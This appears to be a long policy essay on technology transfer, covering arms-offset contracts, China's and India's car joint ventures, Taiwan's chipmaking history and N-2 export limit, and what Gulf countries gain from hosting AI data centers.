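Desouza's *Transfer of Defence Technology to India* gives the example of a helicopter blade. To make the blade under licence, a factory needs to know the alloy, the shape and the forging process. The developer may have run hundreds of expensive trials to find out why that combination worked better than the others. A buyer with the trial records could design a better blade and compete, so the developer sells the manufacturing instructions but keeps the records. Desouza found no reported case, in India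 or elsewhere, of a contract that enabled the recipient to develop its own products, though American help with South Korea's trainer jet came close.

Contracts often restrict what the buyer may do with know-how even after receiving it. Desouza lists clauses that forbid the buyer to modify the product, take it apart, develop a similar one or export it beyond named countries. Others require the buyer to hand its improvements back to the seller, as Japan had to do with the F-2. A factory under such terms might employ excellent engineers but have no legal way to use what they learn.

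Sellers can also keep local workers from seeing the sensitive technology. They may ship a radar or an engine control unit as a sealed component, which the local factory bolts in and returns to the manufacturer for repair. They may withhold source code, as the United States did with the F-16's flight-control program. A buyer without the code can fly the aircraft but may need the seller's help to add a missile of its own. Some sellers export a reduced version, such as the M1 tank without the depleted-uranium armor that the US Army's own tanks have.

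Sellers can also transfer old technology. Desouza writes that countries with cutting-edge weapons are reluctant to share the technology at any price, but may do so once they have a replacement. Offset rules can make this profitable. In the invented deal, unless the contract specified the model, the manufacturer would have earned the same $300 million of credit for a package covering an engine it was about to retire. Few firms sell such technology, so the buyer has little to compare the price with.

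The US government makes some of these decisions. GAO's *Technology Release and Foreign Disclosure* (2026) describes how it decides which military technology and intelligence to share. The Defense Department reviews about 7,000 foreign sales cases a year. An officer in the military service that owns the technology first looks for a policy or precedent that covers the request. If there is none, the service can write a policy, refuse, or send the request to committees that specialize in subjects such as stealth, secure communications, night vision and satellite navigation.

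A request for a stealth fighter may need approval from several committees, and an objection from any one of them means denial. Officials then often try to change the request or the equipment, for instance by looking for a different radio if the objection concerns the radio. Export versions can therefore result from the review itself. The committee for stealth technology also examines anti-tamper protection, the encryption and hardware that make a device hard to open and study.

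One official estimated that more than 70 percent of cases are approved because they continue existing sales. A country can more easily get approval for technology it already has, while a request for something new goes through the most reviewers. Politics can speed up the process. In 2022, reviews for Ukraine that would normally have taken a year took weeks, and some took hours. By May 2026 the department had completed 26 of 33 planned reforms, which mostly concern speed, tracking and coordination. GAO relied largely on officials who work in the system, and it gives no figure for how many requests they refuse.

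### When refusal pays

Commercial rivalry can explain why a company withholds technology. *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) examines when a government would do so for security reasons, even if sharing cost it nothing. The paper's model has two countries with equal amounts of labor. The leader's technology makes its workers more productive than the laggard's in making both consumer goods and weapons.

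The leader first decides whether to share its technology, and the laggard decides whether to accept. Each country then divides its effort between goods and weapons. If peace holds, each keeps its own goods and the weapons are wasted. If there is conflict, each country's share of all the goods equals its share of the weapons.

Suppose the leader can produce 100 units of anything and the laggard 10, and conflict is certain. Each country ends up with a share of all the goods equal to its share of the weapons. The laggard does best by making only weapons. The leader makes about 23 weapons and 77 goods, so it has 70 percent of the weapons and ends up with about 54 goods. If the leader shares its technology, both countries can produce 100 units. Each then makes 50 weapons and 50 goods, and ends up with 50 goods. The leader therefore refuses to share, because it would fall from 54 goods to 50, although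 the laggard would rise from 23 to 50.

The table varies one or two assumptions at a time. Its figures are illustrations calculated from the model's equations, and the payoffs are the goods the leader can expect to end up with.

| Laggard's output before transfer | How much of the leader's technology it can absorb | Chance of peace | Leader's payoff if it refuses | Leader's payoff if it shares | Leader's choice |
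|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | All | None | 54 | 50 | Refuse |
| 20 | All | None | 42 | 50 | Share |
| 20 | 60% | None | 42 | 40 | Refuse |
| 10 | All | 50% | 68 | 75 | Share |

A laggard that starts at a technology level of 20 can already arm heavily, so refusing to share protects the leader less, and the leader gains more from a larger pool of goods. If that laggard can absorb only 60 percent of the technology, it arms more but adds few goods, and the leader refuses again. The countries most likely to be refused are therefore those furthest behind and least able to learn, which Camacho and colleagues call a "low-technology trap." Sharing becomes more attractive when peace is more likely, because each side then spends less on weapons.

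The model suits rivals such as the United States and China better than it suits most arms deals. Washington doesn't expect to fight an ally such as South Korea, but it does worry about competition and about technology leaking to someone else. The model leaves out both concerns, as well as the fees that sellers earn.

Camacho and colleagues tested the theory on patents that inventors from one country took out in another between 1995 and 2018, using sanctions as a sign of possible conflict. Countries in the upper half of the world ranking by patents counted as leaders. Sanctions alone made no clear difference to the number of patents. But under sanctions between a leader and a laggard, fewer patents went to the laggard if the gap was wide, and more if the laggard had many patents of its own. In their main estimates, doubling the gap is associated with about 6 percent fewer patents, and doubling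 the laggard's own patents with about 17 percent more.

These results are consistent with the theory but don't show that governments blocked anything. The gap had a tiny effect until the researchers added the measure of absorptive capacity, and the effect of absorptive capacity was no longer statistically significant when they compared only the top and bottom quarters of countries. Patents are also a doubtful measure of know-how. A patent publishes an invention, and companies usually seek one where they expect to sell or fear being copied. A country may have few patents because it is a small market.

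### Skills fade when the orders stop

Know-how can be lost even after a successful transfer. In January 1947, less than a year and a half after Hiroshima, the new head of the US Atomic Energy Commission found that the country had one usable atomic bomb and few people who could assemble another, because the wartime staff had dispersed. The number of experienced American nuclear weapons designers peaked at about 80 around 1976 and fell to about 50 by the late 1980s. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design work ended and nobody trained successors, the world would, in a qualified sense, have uninvented nuclear weapons.

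Know-how from offset work is especially easy to lose because the work usually depends on one order. Once a factory has delivered the last of 36 licensed fighters, its welders and test engineers leave unless they have other work. A team of 40 that loses 5 percent of its people each year and hires nobody shrinks to about 20 in 14 years. India lost designers this way after the Marut fighter, whereas South Korea's F-16 work overlapped with the design of its own trainer.

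### What to check in a deal

The mechanisms above suggest six conditions for a successful transfer, but no controlled comparison has shown how much each one matters. The conditions are specific enough to check against a contract and the buyer's budget, whether the deal is for fighter jets or a data center.

1. **Shared work.** A stated number of the buyer's engineers work beside the seller's for years, in jobs where they make decisions. Design skills may take five years or more.
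2. **Prior knowledge.** Before signing, the buyer already employs people who do closely related work and funds research in the field.
3. **Reasons and rights.** The package includes test data, source code and the reasons for design choices, and the contract lets the buyer modify the product and develop its own.
4. **Permission.** The seller's government has approved the export of each important item, in the version the buyer expects.
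5. **Proof of skill.** The seller earns its credit or final payment only when a local team does the job without the seller's staff, for example by overhauling an engine that then passes inspection.
6. **A next project.** The buyer has set aside money for further work that will employ the same people when the first order ends.

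## Have local-production rules worked better in civilian industry and chipmaking?

For decades, foreign carmakers could build cars in China only through a joint venture with a Chinese partner, and they could own no more than half of it. Economists call this policy quid pro quo, or technology for market access. It resembles an arms offset because the host country requires technology in return for sales. But the carmakers wanted millions of private customers over many years, while an arms maker usually wants one government order. Economists can also study cars using quality ratings and sales figures, which have no equivalent in the arms trade. Data centers and chip plants are commercial too, so the car factories may be a better guide to them than the fighter deals.

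### Technology for market access in China

A company that knows how to make good engines can apply that knowledge in ten countries at once without using it up. Holmes, McGrattan and Prescott (2015), in *Quid Pro Quo*, call such know-how "technology capital" and study the effects of a country requiring foreign companies to share it in return for market access.

Suppose a carmaker expects to earn $500 million in China, and that sharing its designs will cost it $300 million in sales lost to its partner (these figures are invented). The carmaker would rather enter without sharing them, but it accepts the condition because it still comes out $200 million ahead. If the market were worth only $200 million, it would stay out. The size of the market therefore limits what a government can demand.

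Holmes and colleagues built this bargain into a model of investment among several countries, which made the model fit data on capital flows significantly better. In the model, China gained a lot from the policy and the countries that invested there lost. Prescott (2015) adds in *The Costs of Quid Pro Quo* that, in the long term, the policy also weakens investment in new technology around the world. But Holmes and colleagues' model covers whole economies, so it can't show whether particular engineers learned anything, and its estimate of China's gains assumes that the technology was actually transferred.

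Bai, Barwick and colleagues (2025), in *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading*, tested whether Chinese carmakers learned from their foreign joint-venture partners by comparing the strengths and weaknesses of each model. Chinese cars improved in almost every way after 2001, so a simple before-and-after comparison would credit the joint ventures with all of the improvement. But if a foreign company's cars have excellent engines and mediocre interiors, a Chinese partner that learns from it should become especially good at engines. Chinese carmakers' own models did share more of the strengths of their foreign partners' cars, and the knowledge seems to have spread through workers who changed jobs and through shared suppliers.

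The ownership tie had a small effect, accounting for 8.3 percent of the quality improvement in the partners' own models between 2001 and 2014, relative to models from Chinese companies without such a tie. A 2023 draft of the study estimated that, compared with letting foreign carmakers in without partners, the policy raised the quality of the partners' models by 3.8 to 12.7 percent and their sales by 0.9 to 3.9 percent between 2007 and 2014.

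These estimates leave out whatever companies without a foreign partner learned by hiring the same workers or buying from the same suppliers. Foreign carmakers may therefore have taught Chinese industry much more than the 8.3 percent estimate reflects. But workers and suppliers would also have learned from factories that foreigners owned outright, so little of this additional learning was due to the clause.

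*International Joint Ventures and Internal Technology Transfer vs. External Technology Spillovers* (Jiang, Keller and colleagues, 2024) studied this wider effect across Chinese industry, using records of every international joint venture in China from 1998 to 2007, about a quarter of the world's total. Productivity rose at other Chinese firms in the same industry as a new venture, and firms that did a lot of research gained the most. Comparisons between the Chinese partners and other firms are harder to trust because, according to an earlier draft, foreign investors tended to choose companies that were already larger, more productive and more likely to receive subsidies.

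China eased its joint-venture requirements when it joined the WTO in 2001, and spillovers to other firms then increased. Jiang and colleagues read this as a sign that foreign companies shared more once international rules made China's promises more credible. The increase somewhat weakens the case that the requirements caused the learning, but Chinese firms were also becoming better at learning during those years. The pressure to transfer technology also continued after 2001. According to *Incentivizing Knowledge Transfers* (2025), a theoretical paper that uses the car industry as its example, it only changed from explicit to implicit.

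The same paper explains why some ventures shared more than others. Ventures began with a substantial transfer, but the rest took years, and some foreign companies held back. In the model, a partner that cares more about future business keeps sharing for longer. The paper suggests that Volkswagen's venture with the Shanghai company SAIC was unusually patient, though it infers this from the case and doesn't measure it.

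Results from other industries are similar. *On the Estimation of Cross-Firm Productivity Spillovers with an Application to FDI* (2023) examined Chinese makers of electric machinery from 1998 to 2007. For the median firm, a 1 percent rise in its peers' productivity was associated with a rise of about 0.33 percent in its own productivity. So some of what a firm learned from a foreign investor reached firms without one. The study covers all kinds of foreign investment, so it can't distinguish voluntary sharing from sharing required by a rule.

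China removed the cap on foreign ownership for electric cars in 2018 and for all passenger cars in 2022. By then, the big state companies with the oldest foreign partnerships were not its strongest carmakers. BYD, the largest maker of electric cars, started out in batteries. In 2023 Volkswagen, which had been making cars in Shanghai since the 1980s, paid $700 million for a stake in the Chinese start-up Xpeng and agreed to develop two models with it. Technology had begun to flow from Chinese firms to foreign ones in electric cars, where the old joint ventures had given China little advantage.

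### India's car industry

India's government set up the carmaker Maruti in 1981 and took the Japanese company Suzuki as a minority partner the following year. Suzuki supplied a small car it already made in Japan. The government required Maruti to replace imported parts with Indian ones on a schedule, and by the early 1990s Indian parts made up well over half the value of its cars.

Few Indian suppliers could meet Suzuki's standards at first. Maruti bought shares in some of them, got others to set up near its factory, and arranged licenses from Japanese parts makers. It had a strong motive to train suppliers, because a bad brake from one of them would stop its production line. Arms makers with offset obligations often lack that motive.

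In the 1990s India required foreign carmakers to reach 50 percent local content within three years and 70 percent within five. The United States and the European Union complained to the WTO, a panel ruled against India in 2001, and India dropped the rules. The parts industry kept growing afterward, and India now exports more than $20 billion of car parts a year.

The local-content rules may have worked before they ended, but their effect is hard to separate from those of tariffs and demand. India also kept very high tariffs on imported cars, which gave foreign companies a reason to build locally even without the rules, and buyers in a growing market wanted cheap cars, which depended on cheap parts.

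The gains were in production, at level four on the scale of capability. Suzuki continued to design most of Maruti's cars. The first modern car that an Indian company developed itself was the Tata Indica of 1998, with styling from an Italian firm. Tata had no part in the Suzuki venture, but it had made trucks with Daimler-Benz from 1954 to 1969 and had designed its own trucks for years. It could also buy from a parts industry that Maruti had helped to train.

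### How Taiwan learned to make chips, and India did not

In 1976 Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), a three-year-old state laboratory, bought a chipmaking license from the American electronics company RCA. RCA was losing ground in semiconductors, and the process it sold was well behind the best in the industry. The license came with training, and ITRI sent about 40 engineers to RCA's American plants, where they learned to design and test chips as well as make them.

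ITRI opened a pilot plant in 1977, and within months the share of its chips that worked was higher than at RCA's own plant. The government then gave the engineers new work. In 1980 ITRI spun off United Microelectronics, Taiwan's first commercial chipmaker. In 1987 ITRI supplied the first plant and much of the first staff of TSMC. Some of the engineers trained at RCA became senior executives at both companies, and another later led the chip designer MediaTek.

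The RCA license met nearly all the conditions for successful transfer that the arms cases suggest, including shared work and a follow-on project, but it was not enough by itself. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments, and the Dutch company Philips contributed money and newer technology in return for a large minority stake. Taiwan could also draw on many engineers who had studied and worked in the United States.

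India tried something similar at almost the same time, founding a state company, Semiconductor Complex Limited, in 1976. The company licensed a process from the American firm AMI and began production in 1984. The process was newer than the one RCA had sold to Taiwan, and the company improved on it. In 1989 a fire destroyed the plant. India took about eight years to rebuild it, while the industry passed through several generations of technology. The company eventually became a government research laboratory.

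The comparison is imperfect because nobody knows how the company would have done without the fire. Still, by 1989 Taiwan had several chip companies with private shareholders and foreign customers that could have survived the loss of one building. India had a single plant that sold largely to state customers, and the government had no urgent commercial reason to replace it.

### Who is demanding chip plants now

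American companies supply the chips in the Gulf data-center deals and Washington sets the conditions, but in chip manufacturing the United States is the customer. Its share of world chip fabrication fell from 37 percent in 1990 to under 10 percent in 2024, according to *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*, a US Department of Commerce fact sheet on the January 2026 trade deal with Taiwan.

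Under the deal, Taiwanese companies are to invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production, and Taiwan is to provide another $250 billion in credit guarantees. In return, the United States is offering relief from tariffs under Section 232 of an American trade law, which lets the president tax imports on national security grounds. During the approved construction period, a Taiwanese company building a chip plant in the United States may import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying these tariffs. Once the plant is finished, the allowance falls to 1.5 times its capacity.

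For example, a company that plans an American plant for 100,000 silicon wafers a year may import 250,000 wafers duty-free while it builds and 150,000 afterwards. The finished plant adds 100,000, so the duty-free supply to American customers stays at 250,000, and local output replaces 100,000 imported wafers. This works somewhat like an offset, with avoided tariffs in place of credit. The published terms measure dollars and capacity, and don't require the company to train anyone or share a process with an American company.

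The Supreme Court has since struck down the "reciprocal" tariffs that the deal capped at 15 percent, and Washington has turned to Section 301, a law against unfair trade practices (應 2026, *美援引301條款牽動台美關稅 政院：對台美談判結果有信心*). In November the US trade representative proposed a 15 percent rate for Taiwan that would not be added to ordinary duties. A final decision is due in 2027 (郭 2026, *美301產能調查出爐 對台關稅適用15%不疊加*).

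Chips fall under the separate Section 232 duties. In June Washington had not yet issued its main chip tariff, and Taiwan was still negotiating duty-free quotas and hoped the tariff would come as late as possible, according to 中央社's *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026). By November Taiwan's economy minister believed that preferential treatment for its chips was secure. Taiwanese companies therefore made large promises under the threat of a tariff whose rate they did not know.

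TSMC accounts for most of the money. In July it added $100 billion to its plans for Arizona, for a total of $265 billion and 12 plants, four of them new. The department attributed the increase to the January deal in its release, *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026), where TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, attributed it to strong demand from American customers. Both explanations may be right, but only the first attributes any of the increase to a localization term. At a groundbreaking on December 4, President Trump counted the $100 billion twice and announced $365 billion. TSMC corrected the figure the same day, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026).

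TSMC's first Arizona plant has made 4-nanometer chips in volume since late 2024, and the share of its chips that work is as large as in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment in Arizona*. Chipmakers name each generation of their technology after a length in nanometers, with smaller numbers for newer generations, though the length no longer matches any feature on the chip. The plant has also begun to contribute to TSMC's profits, as Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*.

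TSMC finished the building for its second Arizona plant in 2025 and expects to make 3-nanometer chips there in volume in the second half of 2027. The third plant is to make 2-nanometer and newer chips by the end of the decade, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). TSMC began early work on its first Arizona packaging plant only in 2026. Leading AI chips that begin in Phoenix still need packaging, which joins a processor to its memory and which TSMC does mostly in Taiwan.

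TSMC's Arizona project gives Americans jobs in one of the most advanced factories in the world, but not many. TSMC expects its first three plants there, a $65 billion investment, to employ 6,000 people directly, or one for every $11 million. In 2024 about half of the staff had come from Taiwan. TSMC owns the plants and the process, and no American company gains the right to use either. TSMC is also planning a research center in Arizona, which could teach local engineers more than the production lines do.

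### Taiwan's unwritten limit

Taiwan has also used local-production rules, to keep the newest chipmaking processes at home. For years the government let chipmakers produce abroad only with processes at least one generation behind their best, a limit known as N-1. In early 2025 the economy minister dismissed this as "old rules" and left the decision to companies, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Taiwanese government lifts foreign chip making restrictions*. Officials later announced a stricter limit of two generations, or N-2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban*.

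On December 8, 2026, opposition legislator Liu Shu-pin asked in parliament what law the limit rested on. Science minister Wu Cheng-wen admitted that the government had never written it down, and the premier called it a tacit understanding with industry. 報新聞's *N-2原則未明文化 吳誠文：明年下半年進1.4奈米* (2026) records the exchange. Taiwan does have a law that could support such a limit, the Statute for Industrial Innovation. In April 2025, the legislature amended the statute's article on government approval of overseas investment, but left the cabinet to choose when that article takes effect. As of Chambers' *Investing In... 2026* (2026), a guide by lawyers, the cabinet had not set a date.

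Wu argued that TSMC is nonetheless following the limit. By his rule of thumb, each generation is about 0.7 times the size of the last, so 3 nanometers leads to about 2 and then to 1.4. He said Taiwan will already have moved on to 1.4 when Arizona starts making 3-nanometer chips in 2027. But TSMC's schedule, as GeekRadar gives it, puts volume production of the 1.4-nanometer process in 2028. If moving on means volume production, Arizona could spend some months only one generation behind.

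The government has other ways to hold TSMC to the understanding, including a representative on its board. Wu also said that the lead plant for every advanced process will be in Taiwan. Factories abroad copy a lead plant after its engineers have solved the early problems, so American workers may learn to run a new process without seeing how it was developed, as happened with licensed aircraft production in India.

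A shortage of skilled workers in Taiwan could push more skill abroad than the government intends, because companies that can't send enough of their own engineers to foreign plants have to train local ones. Taiwan produces about 5,000 master's and doctoral graduates a year in fields related to semiconductors, which Wu called insufficient. The total number of science and engineering graduates has fallen by 32 percent since the mid-2000s, from 135,000 to 91,500 a year. The premier told parliament that Taiwan can't supply all the staff for plants abroad, and that companies should use local talent there.

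### Japan and China

Japan subsidized TSMC's factory in Kumamoto, which began volume production at the end of 2024. Sony, Denso and Toyota hold minority stakes, and TSMC holds the majority, which foreign carmakers were not allowed to do in their Chinese joint ventures. The plant makes 12- to 28-nanometer chips, which carmakers and camera makers still need, using technology that TSMC had mastered about a decade earlier. Japan's main condition was that production continue for at least ten years. In February 2026 TSMC told the prime minister that its second plant there would make 3-nanometer chips, far more advanced than those it had originally planned.

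China wants its chip plants to use Chinese machines, wherever the chips are sold. According to press reports from the end of 2025, companies seeking permission to build or expand a plant must show that at least half of the equipment will be domestic, though Beijing has not published the rule. Officials reportedly relax it for advanced production lines, where Chinese suppliers can't yet offer some of the machines. The idea makes sense because toolmakers learn what goes wrong with their machines when a busy factory uses them every day. But the rule also forces chipmakers to use worse machines for a time, which could slow their progress.

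| Who sets the terms | What it wants at home | How it gets it | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Taiwanese chip and packaging plants | Tariff relief, subsidies | One plant in volume production; the next due in the second half of 2027 |
| Japan | TSMC plants for its carmakers and electronics firms | Subsidies | One plant making older chips; a second planned for 3 nanometers |
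| Taiwan | The newest processes and the lead plants | Understanding with industry; board seat | No written rule |
| China | Chinese-made chip equipment | Approval of new plants | Unpublished rule, reported as at least half |

### Market, workers, time and older technology

Taken together, the civilian cases were more successful than most arms offsets. The successes tended to have a large market, trained workers, many years to develop, and technology already behind the frontier, though there is a serious counterexample to each.

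China could demand technology because carmakers badly wanted its customers, and American chip buyers give Washington similar leverage over TSMC. Yet Taiwan had hardly any market for chips in 1976, and RCA sold it technology because RCA needed the money and did not expect to face a Taiwanese rival. A large market seems to help a government obtain a factory, but it is a much weaker guide to how much local companies will learn. The United States has the biggest customers of all and has not obtained TSMC's process.

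The case that trained workers matter is stronger. ITRI's engineers were well educated before they went to RCA, and in China the firms that did the most research gained most from their neighbors' joint ventures. As with arms offsets, though, capable partners might have improved anyway. Bai and colleagues largely avoid this problem by tracing specific strengths from one partner to the other, but they found only a small effect.

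Time also helped Taiwan. TSMC was founded eleven years after the RCA license and took about three more decades to lead the world. But some of China's state carmakers had foreign partners for thirty years and still sold few good cars of their own. In 2012 a former Chinese industry minister compared the joint ventures to opium because the Chinese side had grown used to the easy profits. Years of shared work help only if the local partner has a reason to become independent, as Taiwan's spun-off companies did.

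The claim about older technology has the most support, including RCA's aging process, Suzuki's small car and the first plant in Kumamoto. Arizona is a weak counterexample because, although its chips are only about two generations behind the best, the technology moved between two plants of the same company. Rapidus, a chipmaker that the Japanese government founded with several large companies in 2022, is a better one. IBM is licensing it a 2-nanometer process, and Rapidus sent about 150 engineers to work on it at a research center in Albany, New York. The arrangement closely resembles RCA's with ITRI, except that the technology is at the frontier. IBM sold its chip plants in 2015, so it loses no sales to a Japanese competitor. Rapidus made its first test transistors in 2025 and plans volume production for 2027. If it succeeds, the age of a technology will look less important than whether its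 owner still makes money by keeping it to itself.

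## What does a country gain by hosting an AI data center?

An AI data center may be worth more to its host country than a chip plant. Workers at a chip plant learn to make chips, but a country that controls enough chips can train and run AI models without that knowledge. What the host can do with a data center depends mostly on who owns the site and who operates it. The recent deals take three forms: an American company does both, a local company owns the site and an American company operates it, or a local company does both.

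Local control of data centers is rare. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) cataloged 775 data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, which accounted for 48 percent of the total investment value, while local companies operated 11 percent by value. Among projects meant for AI, the American share by value was 56 percent and the local share was 19 percent. The figures are rough because 36 percent of the total value had no identifiable operator, and they end in 2024, before the Gulf chip deals.

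### An American company owns and operates the site

Saudi ministries and firms will be able to rent computing power in Amazon's Saudi data centers, where they can adapt a published model or even train a new one. They could do the same on chips in Virginia, except where the law requires data to stay in the kingdom. Hosting the site therefore does little to raise the country on the five-level scale of capability. Local staff can guard the building and look after its power and cooling, but Amazon's engineers can manage the machines from abroad.

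A host country has power over the data centers on its soil. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that host governments may have legal authority to make companies disclose data or change how they operate. A government could also send police to seize the site. It would then have the chips but not the operator's accounts or encryption keys, and the company could remotely erase any model weights if the network was still up.

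Host countries have taken over foreign-owned industries before. Saudi Arabia bought out Aramco's American owners between 1973 and 1980, and it kept many of the American staff while Saudis moved into the senior jobs. A data center would lose its value much sooner after a takeover than an oil field, which stays valuable for decades, because chips are out of date within a few years.

### A local company owns the site and an American company operates it

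Khazna, G42's data center subsidiary, is the main developer of Microsoft's AI data centers in the UAE, according to *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. The report's authors toured one of the sites in late 2024. Microsoft operates the data centers, and in late 2024 the US government reportedly approved chips for a Microsoft-run site. Stargate UAE, the 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, looks similar. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centers, lists G42 as the cluster's owner and OpenAI as its user.

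The local owner learns to build data centers quickly and to supply them with power and cooling. Before the war with Iran, the UAE took about 22 months to connect a 100-megawatt site, slightly less than the American average, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). These skills are valuable, but they are only part of level two, operating and maintaining. The American operator does the harder part, keeping the chips working together and deciding which jobs they run.

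*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) defines sovereignty over AI infrastructure as operational control, meaning the ability to observe the system, make and check decisions, and act on them. By that standard, a company can own a building, and even the chips in it, without being sovereign over them. As a landlord, it could still ask for a fixed share of the computing power, jobs for its engineers on the operating team, or the right to keep the chips when the lease ends. No Gulf government has published terms like these.

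A landlord's staff may also be able to get close to a tenant's model weights. G42 and Microsoft representatives told the CSIS visitors that security at the site matched typical American commercial standards. The visitors found no evidence against this, but doubted those standards would be enough as AI improved and governments tried harder to steal it.

G42 wants to be more than a landlord. CSIS reports that the company hoped to build 10 to 100 times more capacity than its agreement with Microsoft provided for, alone or with other partners. But according to Just Security, Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become a US company with mostly American investors. If that happens, Washington will have more oversight of G42's sites, and the sites will be less locally owned.

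### A local company owns and operates the site

Humain runs its own Nvidia and AMD systems in Saudi Arabia. Qai is installing advanced chips in Qatar with MEEZA, a Qatari data center company, according to Gulf Times' *Qai, MEEZA to deliver advanced AI infrastructure services* (2026). If local engineers do the work in such a deal, they learn all of level two. The work is difficult. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected failures interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. A team that has dealt with such failures for a year has a skill it wouldn't have gained by only renting out space for the chips.

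The local company also decides how the chips are used, within the limits of its export license. The US government can refuse to approve the next shipment, but none of the published conditions lets it switch off chips that have already arrived. On July 14, 2026, the Commerce Department put the UAE in the same export category as long-standing NATO allies. G42 can now buy millions of chips without the security conditions on its earlier shipments, according to Just Security.

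A locally run site can hold the weights of any model its owner trains or any model a developer has published. It can hold a closed American model, whose weights are secret, only if the developer chooses to install it there. The table compares the three arrangements, with levels of capability in brackets.

| What the host can do | American owner and operator | Local owner, American operator | Local owner and operator |
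|---|---|---|---|
| Use computing power (1) | As a paying customer | As a customer, or through a share reserved in the lease | Yes, and it chooses the other users |
| Run the site (2) | Power, cooling and security jobs | Construction, power and cooling | Yes, with suppliers' support |
| Adapt published models (3) | On rented chips | On rented or reserved chips | Yes |
| Train its own models (4 or 5) | On rented chips | On rented or reserved chips | Yes, as far as its chips and researchers allow |
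| Design chips (5) | No | No | No |
| Hold the hardware | Only by seizing it | Owns the building, perhaps the chips | Yes |
| Hold closed model weights | Only by theft or legal force | Only by theft or legal force | Only if the developer installs them, or by theft |

The three arrangements do equally little to help a country learn chip design. A country could run Nvidia's chips for decades without learning to design one, and the published deals don't require Nvidia to teach it.

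### How large are the sites?

In 2025, Washington approved the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each for G42 and Humain. Just Security estimates that 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB300, fill a 100-megawatt data center. At that rate, Qai's 100,000 chips would need roughly 290 megawatts.

Mohammed Soliman's rate of 500,000 chips per gigawatt, or 2 kilowatts per chip, gives only 200 megawatts for Qai. Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation, quoted in Combs's *UAE chip deal*, also assumed 2 kilowatts per chip when he estimated that the 5-gigawatt Emirati campus could support 2.5 million chips. The higher figure for Qai may include cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI estimates a whole site's power by multiplying the power of the computing hardware by about 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others. For Qai, that gives 200 × 1.4 = 280 megawatts,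 close to the higher figure. If the Emirati campus's 5 gigawatts also has to cover this overhead, the campus has room for about 1.75 million chips.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) counts only the power capacity of the computing hardware. In November the largest site was New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic, at 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, was second at 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was third at 824. The table compares the Gulf chip approvals with New Carlisle.

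| Approval | Computing hardware | Whole site | Hardware power as a share of New Carlisle's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000 chips (G42 or Humain, 2025) | 70 MW | 100 MW | 7% |
| 100,000 chips (Qai, through 2028) | 200 MW | 290 MW | 19% |
| 300,000 chips (all of Qatar, through 2028) | 600 MW | 860 MW | 58% |

Epoch AI expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A large site also isn't necessarily used for a single training run, and Qai and American operators will split Qatar's 300,000 chips.

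The sites can also be compared by computing power, which Epoch AI measures in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. A GB300 has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so Qai's 100,000 GB300s would equal about 250,000 H100s. The largest site in the world reached that size in the first half of 2025. The computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Epoch AI projects a site equivalent to 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. Qai's chips would provide 7 percent of that, though Qai could reach a higher share by buying newer chips.

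Epoch AI projects that Stargate UAE, the biggest Gulf site, will have the equivalent of 250,000 H100 chips in December 2026 and 2 million by January 2028, more than half the size of the largest site expected by then. War could delay it. If it does reach that size, Emirati engineers would still have little control over its computing power, because OpenAI will be the one using the chips.

### Rent, leverage and risk

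A country can gain a lot from hosting an AI data center without acquiring technical knowledge. American companies are looking for places to build, partly because 70 percent of Americans oppose AI data centers in their area, according to a Gallup poll cited in *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (2026) from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf. The host can charge these companies rent and sell them electricity. It might also gain political leverage, because they can't easily move a data center during a dispute. Brookings, whose project on the subject has funding from Google's philanthropic arm, calls this long-term dependency and compares it, with caveats, to the world's reliance on Taiwan for chips.

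Hosting also has drawbacks. Zanon (2026) reports in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that, at full size, the Emirati campus could use a quarter as much power as the whole country does now. Data centers have also become targets. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon sites in the region on March 1, 2026, and Amazon's servers in Bahrain and the UAE were still offline in July. Gulf leaders had hoped that AI deals would commit Washington to their defense.

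Just Security calculated how much the war might cost a new site, assuming a six-month delay, a 10 percent increase in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and annual war insurance costing 0.5 percent of the investment. Under those assumptions, a data center in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States. A host may then have to offer American companies cheaper power or better terms, which leaves it less room to ask for jobs or training.

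### What have hosts trained so far?

The UAE trained a large model before any of these deals. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a state research center in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters (weights) and was for a time one of the strongest models that anyone could download. The institute trained it on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon. A country can therefore reach level four, producing to another's design, without owning the chips.

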